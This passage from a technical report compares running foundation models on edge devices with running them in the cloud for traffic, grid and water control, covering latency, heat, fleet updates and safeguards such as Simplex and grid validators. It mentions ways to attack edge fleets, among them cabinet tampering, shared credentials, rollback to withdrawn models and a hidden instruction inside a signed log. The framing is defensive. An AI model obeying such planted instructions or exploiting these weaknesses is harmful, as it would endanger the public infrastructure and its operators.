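| Fast protective relay recognises a short circuit | 20 to 40 milliseconds | No, it is at least 100 times too slow |
| Warning of a collision at a junction | Under a second | No |
| Choosing the next signal phase | 5 to 30 seconds | Usually, but with little margin at the lower end |
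| Scheduling a pump for the evening's demand | Minutes to an hour | Yes |

Even a one-token answer would be too slow for the relay, because a single token takes 67 milliseconds at this speed, more than three cycles of the current on a 50 Hz grid. The model is too slow for fast electrical protection, collision avoidance, or stopping a pump during a sudden pressure surge. It is fast enough for most forecasting and scheduling, and for choosing traffic signal phases if it is reliably on time.

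### Where the time goes

A language model first processes its input, then produces its answer one token at a time:

total time = time to read the input + (output tokens ÷ tokens per second)

The device can process many input tokens together, but each output token depends on the ones before it. For every output token, the device also has to fetch nearly all of the model's weights from memory. This sets an approximate upper limit:

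tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

The faster version of the Jetson Orin Nano can read 102 GB a second from memory, which limits a 7-billion-weight model compressed to 3.9 GB to about 26 tokens a second. The larger Jetson AGX Orin can read about 205 GB a second, but if the same model is left uncompressed, it takes up 14 GB and is limited to about 15 tokens a second.

Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing at the Edge*, timed a compressed vision-language model with about 2 billion weights. Its answers averaged about 120 tokens.

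| Hardware | Reading the input | Output speed | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5, main processor | 2.7 s | 5.9 tokens/s | 22.8 s |
| Raspberry Pi 5, added AI accelerator | 2.3 s | 16.3 tokens/s | 9.7 s |
| Jetson Orin Nano, main processor | 1.9 s | 16.1 tokens/s | 9.4 s |
| Jetson Orin Nano, graphics processor | 0.7 s | 24.9 tokens/s | 5.6 s |

The model spends most of its time writing the answer, so limiting the answer's length makes it respond much sooner. But when Liao and colleagues cut answers off at 32 tokens on the Jetson's graphics processor, only 32% were correct, compared with 64% at a limit of 256. They ran each of the 25 questions once, so these percentages are rough. Training the model to answer briefly might reduce accuracy less than cutting its answers off.

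Some jobs need only one token. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) describes a system that classifies charger faults from the model's first output step, which is faster than writing a full diagnosis. Its median decision time was 67 milliseconds, and 99% of decisions took no more than 187 milliseconds.

Short inputs and outputs also help REACT, a driving model with about 500 million weights that adjusts a car's planned path after a hazard alert from the roadside. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Edge-Based Multimodal Sensor Data Fusion with Vision Language Models (VLMs)* that it responds in 0.57 seconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 8 metres. The board was a Jetson AGX Orin according to the abstract, but the older AGX Xavier according to the description of the experiments.

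REACT reached this speed with inputs of about 1,500 tokens. With 2,200 tokens and more detailed images, it took 1.67 to 2.03 seconds. Without the module that lets the model output only corrections to the planned path, it averaged 3.46 seconds. Yang and colleagues also tried the smaller Orin Nano but left it out of their results because its limited memory made the model much slower.

Compression did not reliably save time. REACT was about as fast with 8-bit weights as with 16-bit ones. The memory formula gives only an upper limit on speed. A device can fetch smaller weights faster, but it may lose the time saved when it converts them back before each calculation.

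### Averages and worst cases

Engineers need to know the model's longest response time, or at least how often it misses its deadline, because an average of 0.57 seconds does not show how often an answer takes longer than a second.

*Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) reports that the slowest of 300 runs took 186 milliseconds for a compressed Llama 3 model with 1 billion weights, 250 milliseconds with 8 billion and 613 milliseconds with 70 billion. The models ran on a powerful workstation, so a roadside board would be slower. Even on the workstation, up to about 1% of future answers could take longer than these times, at 95% confidence.

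An attacker can also craft inputs that make a model compute for longer.

### How a long input fills the memory

A model stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token in every layer, so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. This storage grows with the combined length of the input and the answer:

context memory in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

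Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes of memory, or about 0.13 MB. Some older models of similar size need four times as much.

On an 8 GB board, the compressed weights take about 4.5 GB. If the operating system and camera software use another 1.5 GB, the remaining 2 GB holds about 15,000 tokens. A day of readings taken every minute, at ten tokens each, would nearly fill this space, as would a dozen images at about 1,200 tokens each, the average in the tests by Liao and colleagues.

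When memory runs out, the software may stop, discard older text or move data to slower storage. In their March 2026 survey of foundation models on edge hardware, Grover and colleagues warn that large model weights leave little memory for sensor data, and that a small increase in demand can then delay other programs or cause the device to restart. Operators can prevent much of this by limiting input length, but they have to test the device at that limit because short inputs would not reveal the problem.

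### Heat

Processors slow down, or throttle, when they get too hot. In a room at about 20 °C, the main processor of a Raspberry Pi 5 began to throttle after 14 to 17 minutes of continuous use, and its output speed fell by about 24%. The Jetson Orin Nano, which has a fan, stayed below 65 °C throughout the same study's half-hour test. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), one phone model also slowed by 15% and another by 41.5%.

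A cabinet in the sun is much hotter than a laboratory. Lu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *ThermE*, ran an 8-billion-weight model continuously on a Jetson AGX Orin in a chamber at 48 °C. The board began to throttle after 22 minutes, so a five-minute acceptance test would have missed the slowdown. Between 45 and 150 minutes, the wait for the first token was 2.43 times the reference level, and the time for each later token was 1.11 times the reference level. The processors returned to full speed only after a restart.

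Lu and colleagues reduced the problem with software that predicts the heat from upcoming work and adjusts the workload and processor speeds in advance. At 65 °C, it missed its response targets on 5.7% of requests, compared with 31.4% for the standard software. Hot weather still slowed responses. Their figures imply that a 14-billion-weight model with a 512-token input takes about 14 seconds to produce a 60-token answer at 30 °C and 24 seconds at 70 °C. Hot afternoons can also bring high electricity demand, so a model in a grid cabinet might be slowest when the operator needs it most.

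### Competition with other programs

The processors on an edge board usually share one memory. A language model reads its weights from it so often that it can delay other programs, even those running on a different processor.

Mei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EdgePace*, measured missed deadlines on a Jetson Orin Nano that processed video from four cameras. The software had 33 milliseconds to finish each frame before the next arrived. When a language model with only 1.5 billion weights ran alongside it, the software missed 18.3% of its deadlines. In a separate test, heavy calculation on the graphics processor had almost no effect, but heavy memory traffic made the software miss 72.8% of its deadlines.

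A model that only gives advice may still be unsafe, even if everyone ignores the advice, because it could slow conventional software running on the same board, such as software that counts vehicles or detects faults. The operator could avoid this by giving the model its own board.

Mei and colleagues instead wrote a scheduler that briefly pauses the model when the cameras need memory. It reduced missed deadlines to 7.7%, while the model kept about 72% of its speed. A simple first-come, first-served rule reduced missed deadlines further, to 3.6%, but slowed the model so much that every answer was out of date by the time it arrived. Some control programs have even less time than the cameras. The robot controller in *Ripple* (2026), for example, runs every 20 milliseconds.

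### How delays spread from sensing to action

A delay in one program can affect everything that depends on it. Grover and colleagues describe a chain in which competition for memory delays the sensor data, the model then waits for its input, and the software combines readings taken at different moments. By the time the controller acts, the scene has already changed. An engineer might mistake the result for a model error, although the model's answer was correct for the data it received.

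One survey cites irregular delays of 5 to 20 milliseconds from the operating system alone on Jetson-class boards. These figures come from earlier studies, mostly of robots, which need faster control than a traffic signal or a pump. A delay of a few milliseconds matters little at a junction, but a growing queue of requests could be a serious problem.

Suppose a camera sends a request every 3 seconds and the model takes 4 seconds to answer each one. After an hour, the camera has sent 1,200 requests and the model has answered 900. A new request then waits 20 minutes while the model answers the 300 ahead of it. The software can avoid this by discarding old frames and sending only the latest, though it may then miss a brief event. It should also attach the time of the image to each answer, so that the controller can reject answers that are too old.

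### The cloud has delays too

A cloud service adds network delay, but its processors are much faster than a small device's. *SLA-Aware Distributed LLM Inference Across Device-RAN-Cloud* (Nguyen et al., 2026) compared running a vision-language model on the device, in the radio access network (RAN) and in the cloud. Using images from a robot's camera, the model had to choose one of four movement commands and could add a short explanation. The ranges in the table cover several versions of the model. The device ran only versions with 3 billion weights, while the other two locations also ran versions with 7 billion.

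| Where the model ran | Average time | Answers within 0.5 s | Answers within 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin NX on site | 4.7–5.4 s | 0% | 0% |
| Server close to the mobile network | 0.39–0.61 s | 0–99.0% | 99.8–100% |
| Data centre in Mumbai | 0.51–0.64 s | 0–32.9% | 100% |

Although the data centre was in another country, the network round trip took only about 84 milliseconds. On the Jetson, the first part of an answer arrived after about 0.35 seconds, so most of the delay came from producing the rest. Both compressed 4-bit versions of the model were slower on the device than the 16-bit version. A nearby server was the best choice for the half-second deadline, but only with some versions of the model.

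These results are weak evidence about the cloud's worst case because each version answered 903 requests over a few minutes on a working connection. If the connection fails for an hour, a cloud answer may be an hour late or never arrive, while a local model keeps working. An operator therefore has to compare the device's usual delay with how often the connection fails and for how long.

### Smaller models and slower jobs

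Supporters of edge models can reply that operators should choose a smaller model or a task that allows more time. Small neural networks can be very fast. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026) tested networks built for specific tasks in fusion control. On an ordinary processor core with real-time priority, the slowest response took at most about 29 microseconds longer than the median, far less than the 20 milliseconds in one grid cycle.

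But those networks are not foundation models. Their speed is a reason to use narrow software for fast jobs, but narrow software lacks the general abilities that advocates want at the edge. Smaller foundation models also give up some ability for speed. REACT was faster with 256 million weights than with 500 million, but its predictions were less accurate. Time-series models are easier to run in time, because some have at most a few million weights and an hourly forecast leaves plenty of time.

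Using edge devices only for slower jobs solves most of the timing problem, but it also makes the cloud more practical. A utility that plans its pumping an hour ahead can wait half a second for a data centre to respond and can usually tolerate a ten-minute outage, especially if a conventional controller keeps the pumps running. An edge device has a clearer advantage at a remote pumping station that may lose its connection for a day, if the station's decisions can wait several seconds.

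## Is a fleet of devices harder to protect and correct than a cloud service?

A fleet is all of one operator's edge devices that run the same model or versions of it. It is harder to protect than a cloud service because strangers can reach the hardware, and harder to correct because a device that is offline or keeps crashing can't receive a fix. But a faulty update can reach every site at once in either design, and how far it spreads depends mostly on how the operator releases it. The best evidence comes from failures of ordinary software, as there seems to be no public record of a faulty foundation model spreading through a fleet of signal cabinets, meters or pumping stations.

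The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a government agency, said in July 2026 guidance on edge AI that offline operation can delay patching and oversight. It also noted that edge AI is often hybrid, with devices processing data locally but relying on the cloud for model updates, monitoring or fallback. The operator of a hybrid fleet therefore has to protect both thousands of devices and a central service.

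### Edge and cloud compared

| Question | Fleet of edge devices | Cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| Who can touch the hardware? | Contractors, and anyone who breaks into a cabinet or meter | The provider's staff, in guarded buildings |
| Who sees inputs and outputs? | The operator, but only if the device records and sends them | The provider, and the operator through its logs |
| How fast can someone withdraw a faulty model? | Minutes for devices that are online, potentially days or weeks for the rest | Usually minutes, once someone has found the fault |
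| How many versions run at once? | Often several, because some devices miss updates | Usually one or two, chosen centrally |
| What does a lost connection do? | The model keeps working, but nobody can monitor or correct it | The site gets no answers |
| How far can one breach spread? | One device, or the whole fleet if devices share a key or the attacker controls the update server | Potentially every customer of the service |
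| How far can one defect spread? | Every device that receives it | Every site that uses the service |

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (September 2026) attributes many of these differences to the customer taking over more of the work that separate companies do in the cloud, where they run and vouch for the hardware, the platform and the model. Microsoft sells cloud services and security products, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the edge as hard to secure without help. The paper contains no measurements, but readers can assess its reasoning about what each protection proves without trusting the company.

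### What an intruder at the cabinet could do

Someone who opens a signal cabinet might copy the model, alter it, or take the keys the device uses to log in to the operator's network. Microsoft distinguishes theft of stored files from theft of files that a program is using. Disk encryption protects the data on a stolen storage card, but the device has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls the running software may be able to read them from memory.

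Model theft, like the attacks on forecasting models, matters most when the operator has adapted the model privately. A stolen copy may also reveal information about its training data. Wingarz and colleagues describe attacks that infer from a finished model whether a particular record was in its training data, which could matter if an operator trained the model on household meter readings.

Stolen login credentials could do more damage than stolen model weights, because if all 10,000 cabinets use the same password, an intruder who opens one has the password for the rest. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tells operators to remove fixed passwords from firmware, the device's built-in software, and to give each AI system its own identity and short-lived credentials. It also suggests encrypting the model separately for each device, so that a copied file won't work on another one.

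Attackers can tamper with conventional equipment too. In an example from the Canadian guidance, an attacker who never touches a machine-learning model raises a pressure alarm's threshold from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch, so the alarm stays silent at dangerous pressures. Sen and Dasgupta add that intruders may install malicious firmware or cause a malfunction by manipulating a device's surroundings.

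Memory faults can change a model without any intruder, for example when radiation or an ageing chip flips a bit. The 4-bit weight in the earlier example has a stored value of 2 and a step of 0.05, so the device reads it as 0.10. If the first bit flips, the stored value changes from 0010 (2 in binary) to 1010, which is −6 in the usual signed notation, and the device reads −0.30. One such error among 7 billion weights would probably have no visible effect. An error in a scaling factor would be worse, because it changes every weight that shares it. Servers usually have memory that corrects single flipped bits, but many cheaper boards do not.

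There is little evidence about these threats on edge hardware. Microsoft, the Canadian Centre and Sen and Dasgupta discuss them in general terms and report no tests on particular boards. Huang and colleagues' argument that low-precision weights are easier to sabotage rests on how computers store numbers. Copying an unencrypted file from a storage card takes little skill, but it is unclear how easily an attacker could flip chosen bits in a language model on a Jetson board.

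### What each protection proves

A digital signature shows whether a model file has changed since its developer approved it. The developer's software calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and signs it with a secret key. The device recalculates the hash and uses the matching public key to check it against the signature. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the device can refuse to load the altered file. Secure Boot applies a similar check to the software that starts the device.

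Attestation gives the operator evidence of which software a device is running. At start-up, each program calculates the hash of the next one before handing over to it, and a security chip combines these hashes into a single record:

new record = hash(old record, hash of the next program)

The operator's server then sends the device a random number. The chip signs the record together with this number, which prevents an intruder from replaying an old answer. If the record matches an approved one, the server can give the device its keys or a new model.

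Microsoft recommends combining attestation with provenance, which is evidence of where a model came from and how it was built. An approved device can still load a poisoned model, and a genuine model can run on a compromised device.

| Protection | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed model | The holder of the signing key approved this exact file | Whether the model is safe, or is the latest version |
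| Start-up attestation | Which software the device loaded | Whether someone has taken over that software since |
| Key held in a security chip | A message came from this particular chip | Whether a legitimate program requested the message |
| Telemetry (regular status reports) | What the device recorded and sent | Whether its sensors were right, and what it failed to record |
| Staged updates | How the update worked on the first devices | How it will work in conditions they did not meet |

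Microsoft points out that a signature on a document or other data shows where the data came from, but not whether it is safe for a model to interpret. For example, a signed maintenance log could still contain a hidden instruction.

A model's signature remains valid after the model is withdrawn. If a developer replaces version 7 because of a security flaw, an intruder might reinstall it, and the device would accept it. The device can prevent this by keeping a minimum version number and refusing anything older. But if the operator raises the minimum to 8 too soon and version 8 turns out to be faulty, the device can't go back to version 7.

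Signing also makes every device depend on one key, and anyone who steals it can produce a malicious model that they all accept. Sen and Dasgupta warn that a compromised update server can also spread malicious code widely. They add that secure hardware areas slow programs down and remain vulnerable to some attacks that exploit physical signals or timing. Many of the smallest devices, they note, don't fully support these secure areas.

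The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends telemetry that records the hashes of a device's firmware and model, its attestation results, the condition of its sensors and statistics about the model's outputs. An operator can use the hashes to count how many devices run each version, and might see from the statistics that hundreds of cameras stopped reporting accidents after an update. A device without a connection should store signed records and send them once it reconnects. The operator also has to choose alert thresholds carefully, because drift tests alone can produce hundreds of false alarms a day across a large fleet.

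### One faulty update at 10,000 intersections

Suppose an operator runs a vision-language model on a device at each of 10,000 intersections. A new release, version 8, wrongly reports an empty road whenever the camera lens is wet. The operator sends it to the whole fleet at 2 a.m., when 600 devices are offline, and the other 9,400 install it. Rain starts at 7 a.m. Engineers find the fault by 7:40 and order every device to return to version 7, but by then the storm has cut off 300 of the updated devices.

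| Devices | State after the order |
|---|---|
| 9,100 | Return to version 7 within minutes, if they kept a copy |
| 300 | Keep running version 8 until they reconnect |
| 600 | Never installed version 8 |

A device that keeps the old version of its model in storage needs only a short command to switch back to it. Without that copy, the device has to download the model again, which for a 3.9 GB model over a mobile link of 5 megabits a second takes 3.9 × 8,000 ÷ 5 = 6,240 seconds, or about an hour and 45 minutes.

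Being offline protects 600 of the devices, as long as the server no longer offers them version 8 when they reconnect, but it prolongs the fault on the other 300. Microsoft says that disconnected devices cannot rely on live revocation, which means withdrawing permission over the network. It recommends giving each device a renewable lease on models and keys, which ends when fresh evidence about the device no longer matches an approved state.

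If the operator required renewal every 24 hours, version 8 would stop within a day on all 300 devices. But the rule would also stop a good version 7 at any intersection that stayed offline for more than a day, and working without a connection is one of the main reasons to use an edge device. The operator could set the renewal period according to what the model does. A model that only describes traffic might need renewal every week, while one that requests longer green lights might need it every hour.

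A crash is much harder to correct remotely than a wrong answer. If version 8 made every device crash before it could connect, no command would reach any of the 9,400 devices. Twenty crews, each repairing 12 cabinets a day, would need about 39 days (9,400 ÷ 240) to visit them all. The operator can avoid most of these visits if separate start-up software returns each device to the previous version after, say, three failed starts.

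A staged release would have limited the crash to the first group of devices, but it might have missed the wet-lens fault. Suppose the operator tries version 8 at 100 intersections for a week, and a fault appears at any one of them on an average of one day in 1,000. If the appearances are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^(100 × 7) ≈ 50%

After a full release, the same fault would appear about ten times a day. The formula is also too optimistic for a fault caused by rain, which would not appear in a dry week. The first group should include wet, dark and busy intersections, or the operator should test those conditions beforehand.

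If the same model runs in a data centre instead, every intersection sends it pictures. When the rain starts, version 8 gives wrong answers for every wet camera that is online. At 7.40 the provider switches all requests back to version 7, which corrects the answers within minutes, and no cabinet keeps the faulty version. The provider could also have tried version 8 on 1% of requests first. However, intersections without a connection get no answers, and a data centre failure would stop the model at all 10,000 intersections. Getting no answer may be safer than getting a wrong one if conventional controllers can run the signals alone.

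### Do edge failures stay local?

When edge devices fail independently, their failures stay small, as supporters say. If each of 10,000 devices has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking down on a given day, about ten will do so each day, and rarely more than 20. If the devices instead break down only because of a shared defect, which has a one-in-1,000 chance each day of being triggered everywhere, the average is still ten a day, but on most days none fail and on rare days all 10,000 do. Devices can also cause trouble together when none of them is defective, as with the batteries that all respond to one price.

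In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a failure of this kind. CrowdStrike's software runs on each customer's computers and receives regular updates from a central service. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later. The update crashed Windows computers that received it, but not those that were offline throughout that period. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

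CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crashes to a new detection feature that defined 21 input fields, while the code on the computers supplied only 20. Earlier tests and updates accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. The July update required a particular value there, so the software tried to read a value that did not exist and crashed Windows. The program that checked updates had approved the file because it was also written to expect 21 inputs.

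A digital signature would not have prevented this failure. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* addresses how the company protects these files from tampering, but the faulty file came from CrowdStrike itself.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not apply these safeguards to the frequent content updates, which it treated as configuration data, so a customer who had stayed a version behind could still receive the faulty file. An operator of edge models could make the same mistake by releasing new weights in stages but sending a revised prompt or alarm threshold to every device at once.

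Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave a workaround for machines that could not stay online long enough to receive the correction. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reported that staff had to apply it by hand on each computer unless an administrator could automate the work. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, compared with before the update. Those figures include sensors on computers that never crashed, so they overstate how quickly the affected machines recovered.

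These were office computers and servers, and the faulty file was not an AI model. But like the devices in an edge fleet, each machine ran its own copy of the same software and took updates from one source.

### Cloud services fail widely too

Supporters of running models on edge devices can cite the outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) dates it from 11.48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October to 2.20 p.m. the next day, about 14 and a half hours. It began in the system that maintains the network address of a database service in Northern Virginia. In that system, three copies of a program apply new address lists. One copy was running late and replaced a new list with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the database with no address.

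AWS had placed the three copies in separate locations so that one failure would not stop them all, but this did not help because the copies shared a design flaw. Automatic repair also failed, and engineers restored the address by hand after about two and a half hours. By then the fault had spread to services that depended on the database. The software that manages AWS's servers had built up such a backlog that it could not catch up until engineers limited new requests and restarted parts of it.

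The outage affected customers differently. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. Rented servers that were already running kept running, so a traffic model on one of them might have kept working if it did not need the database. A model that needed to start extra servers for the morning rush would probably have failed. Most of the trouble stayed in the Northern Virginia region, but some customers elsewhere could not log in or run certain queries because these functions depended on that region. A model on an edge device could have kept running throughout the outage.

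Google's outage of 12 June 2025 spread further. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's incident report. Google had released new code region by region without triggering its faulty part, much as CrowdStrike's new feature had passed its earlier tests. Two weeks later, a policy change with blank fields triggered the fault, and Google's systems copied that change around the world within seconds.

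Central monitoring can fail along with the service, as it did in the same outage. Google did not post its first public notice until about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects website traffic, had an outage in November 2025 involving a machine-learning model. The model scores each web request on whether it comes from an automated program, and Cloudflare sends it a new list of input features every few minutes. A database change added duplicate entries to the list, which pushed it past a limit of 200, and the software on machines throughout the network failed (Cloudflare, 2025).

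For customers still using an older version of Cloudflare's software, the model failed without an error message. It gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real visitors. An edge model might similarly report an empty road at every intersection, and an operator who monitored only for crashes would not notice.

The table compares how long each company took to remove the original fault with how long full recovery took.

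| Outage | Original fault removed after | Recovery | Work on individual customer machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | About 99% of sensors online after nearly 11 days | Yes, often by hand |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | 40 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes in the slowest region, longer for some products | No |
| AWS, October 2025 | 2 hours 37 minutes | About 14.5 hours | No |
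| Cloudflare, November 2025 | About 3 hours | About 5 hours 40 minutes | No |

CrowdStrike removed its fault faster than AWS or Cloudflare, but recovery took far longer because the damage was on customers' own machines. The figures come from the companies responsible and measure slightly different things. Four famous outages also cannot show how often either design fails. But they are good evidence that a central update can make edge devices fail worldwide, and that repairs take longest when someone has to work on each machine.

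Physical failures tend to stay fairly local, whether the model runs on a fleet of devices or in the cloud. A cut cable at one intersection stops one device. In October 2026, Google Cloud reported that a power failure at one data centre had stopped work in one zone of its London region, although services elsewhere in the region also had problems.

### What comes from the edge and what from poor management

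Some differences between a fleet and a cloud service would remain even if the operator managed everything well. Strangers could still reach a roadside cabinet, nobody could monitor or correct a device while it was offline, and some repairs would require a site visit. Edge devices would also keep the advantage of being able to run during a network failure or a cloud outage.

Management failures include shared passwords, unsigned models, missing records of which version each device runs, updates sent to every device at once, and having no previous version to return to. Cloud providers make similar mistakes, as Google did when it copied unchecked policy data worldwide. CrowdStrike's recovery took a long time partly because of a management failure, the unstaged update, and partly because the crashed software was on millions of separate machines, which slowed repairs.

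Edge devices are probably more likely than cloud services to be poorly managed, because their operators have more to do and may have fewer people to do it. A cloud provider can spread the cost of a security team over many customers, while a town with 200 signal cabinets might have one technician. For roughly this reason, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives smaller organisations simpler advice, such as using a managed monitoring service and setting alerts for changed model hashes. The town could gain expertise by paying a vendor to run the whole fleet, but the vendor's update server could then reach every cabinet in every town the vendor serves.

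## Can an independent check contain the model's errors?

A simple check outside the model can enforce any limit that engineers have written down, even if nobody understands how the model works. It cannot catch hazards that those limits don't cover, and it fails along with the model when both rely on the same faulty reading. The evidence comes from simulations, and none of the studies below reports running a foundation model on an edge device.

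### A simple controller behind a complex one

The established engineering pattern for an independent check is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. A complex controller runs the equipment most of the time because it performs better. When it is about to push the equipment out of its safe range, a small piece of decision logic switches to a much simpler controller that engineers have thoroughly verified.

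The simple controller has to take over while it can still prevent the harm. For a water tank that must not rise above 4 metres, the latest safe moment follows from how fast the level can change:

takeover level = highest safe level − fastest rise × (time between checks + time to stop the pump)

Suppose the level can rise by at most 0.6 metres an hour, the logic checks it every 10 minutes, and the pump takes up to 5 minutes to stop. The takeover level is 4 − 0.6 × (15 ÷ 60) = 3.85 metres. If the level is 3.84 metres at one check, the model may keep pumping. By the next check the level could reach 3.94 metres. The simple controller would then stop the pump, and the water would peak at no more than 3.99 metres. Control should return to the model only at a clearly lower level, such as 3.5 metres, or the two controllers could keep switching.

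This calculation does not involve the model, but it depends on a correct level reading, a correct figure for the fastest rise, and a pump that stops on command.

### A language model that adjusts a signal controller

Wei, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Virtual Traffic Police*, leave a conventional controller in charge of the lights and let a language model change some of its settings after an incident. One of the controllers they tested is MaxPressure, the rule that compares queues. It picks the signal phase with the highest score:

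score of a phase = sum over its lanes of (weight × pressure)

Pressure measures how much longer the queue is before the junction than after it. If an accident blocks a lane with a pressure of 20, the controller would still give that lane the green light over an open lane with a pressure of 12, wasting the green time. The language model reads a description of the accident and sets the blocked lane's weight to zero, so the controller gives the open lane the green light instead.

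The controller can choose only among four phases, each with a green light of 15 to 45 seconds and a yellow light of 3 seconds. As at the Cologne junction, no phase gives conflicting roads a green light at the same time.

The language model also receives similar cases from a small database of past incidents. A second call to a language model evaluates the new settings and stores the verdict in that database for future use. Wei and colleagues call this step a verifier, but in their published algorithm a bad verdict does not stop the settings from reaching the controller. They leave a safety filter to future work.

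The experiments simulated one junction for an hour at a time and called the models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, over the internet. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and would need about 377 GB even at 4.5 bits per weight, so it could not run in a signal cabinet. After a simulated accident in heavy traffic, the full system cut the average delay under MaxPressure from 306 to 232 seconds. The table shows two incidents missing from the database, again with MaxPressure and heavy traffic. The first figure in each pair is for DeepSeek-V3 and the second is for GPT-4o.

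| | Controller alone | Model with a basic prompt | Full system, first time | Full system, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ambulance delay | 97.6 s | 65.1 / 71.5 s | 5.2 / 71.0 s | 0 / 6.3 s |
| Elderly pedestrians who finished crossing on green | 29.7% | 4.1% / 16.2% | 84.5% / 98.0% | 98.7% / 98.7% |

Far fewer elderly pedestrians finished crossing with the basic prompt, which left out the past cases and the step-by-step instructions, than with no language model. The controller enforced its limits throughout, including a minimum green of 30 seconds for the phases that pedestrians use. Someone walking at 1.3 metres a second covers 39 metres in 30 seconds, but the elderly pedestrians in the simulation walked at 0.7 metres a second and covered only 21 metres. The minimum green was too short for them, so the model's decisions could harm them while staying within the controller's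 limits.

### Sending critical scenes to the large model

*VLMLight* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes close to reversing Simplex, because its large models take over when the situation is critical. A vision-language model describes the camera images from each road, and a language model uses the descriptions to decide what should control the lights. A small reinforcement-learning controller handles routine traffic. If there is an ambulance or something else unusual, language models choose the next phase instead.

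The software then checks the chosen phase against a list of those the junction allows at that moment. If the models repeatedly fail to name an allowed phase, the small controller decides. This check can catch invalid choices, but Wang and colleagues report that these were rare. Without this final step, the average wait for emergency vehicles at one junction rose only from 7.5 to 8.1 seconds.

The simulations covered three real junctions, and the models, with 32 and 72 billion weights, ran on a server with five data-centre processors. In another test, the 32-billion-weight vision model was replaced with one of 7 billion, which is closer to what an edge device could hold. The table compares both versions with IntelliLight, a learned controller that does not use cameras.

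| Average travel time of emergency vehicles | IntelliLight | 32-billion-weight vision model | 7-billion-weight vision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songdo, South Korea | 70.0 s | 49.9 s | 76.1 s |
| Yau Ma Tei, Hong Kong | 33.2 s | 13.5 s | 30.3 s |
| Massy, France | 54.8 s | 45.4 s | 62.6 s |

With the smaller vision model, emergency vehicles at two of the three junctions took longer than under IntelliLight. Wang and colleagues think the model missed some emergency vehicles and mistook ordinary ones for them. The check could not catch either mistake, because a green light can be legal even when the model is wrong about which vehicles are emergency vehicles.

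According to the abstract, ordinary traffic is slowed by less than 1%. This is true at Songdo, but at the other two junctions average travel times were about 5% longer than with the best learned controller. The simulator had no pedestrians, cyclists or bad weather. A full decision took 9 to 11 seconds on the server, which is too slow for some signal changes.

### Trying a switching action on a copy of the grid

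Operators of an electricity grid can test a proposal in a simulation before anything moves. Suppose lines A and B can each carry 400 amperes. Line A is carrying 420 and line B 350, and a language model proposes opening one switch and closing another to move some customers from A to B. The software makes the change on a simulated copy and tests every line:

current on the line ≤ the line's limit

| | Line A | Line B | Result |
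|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 420 A | 350 A | A is overloaded |
| First proposal: move 60 A | 360 A | 410 A | Rejected, B would be overloaded |
| Second proposal: move 30 A | 390 A | 380 A | Accepted, if voltages are also within limits |

In a real grid, the software has to solve the power-flow equations for the whole network, because current does not move neatly from line to line. Solving them also gives the voltages.

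Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind in *Grid-Agent*. A language model plans a series of actions, such as operating switches, adding batteries or cutting some customers' demand. Other software carries out the plan on a simulated copy of the grid. A validator then looks for lines and voltages outside their limits and for places cut off from supply. If the plan has not reduced these problems, the system undoes it and the model tries again.

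Zhang and colleagues tested six commercial models from OpenAI and Google on three standard test networks, with up to 29 simultaneous violations. Four of the models resolved every case. The two smallest resolved 63% and 44%, which is a poor sign for edge devices, though a failure meant only that the simulated grid still had a problem. The fastest model took under 6 seconds on average, and the two largest took more than 16. Zhang and colleagues call the work exploratory and have not compared the plans with those of conventional optimisation software.

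### How strict the check has to be

A grid that is already overloaded may need several actions to recover, and the first may leave it still overloaded. The check therefore needs a rule for what counts as progress, and some obvious rules are unsafe. One such rule accepts any action that reduces the total overload. If line A is 20 amperes over its limit, an action that leaves lines A and B each 9 over reduces the total from 20 to 18 but overloads a second line. A stricter rule also rejects actions that overload a new line, but it is still unsafe. If two lines are each 10 over, it would accept an action that leaves one 19 over and the other 0.1 over, which puts one line in much more danger.

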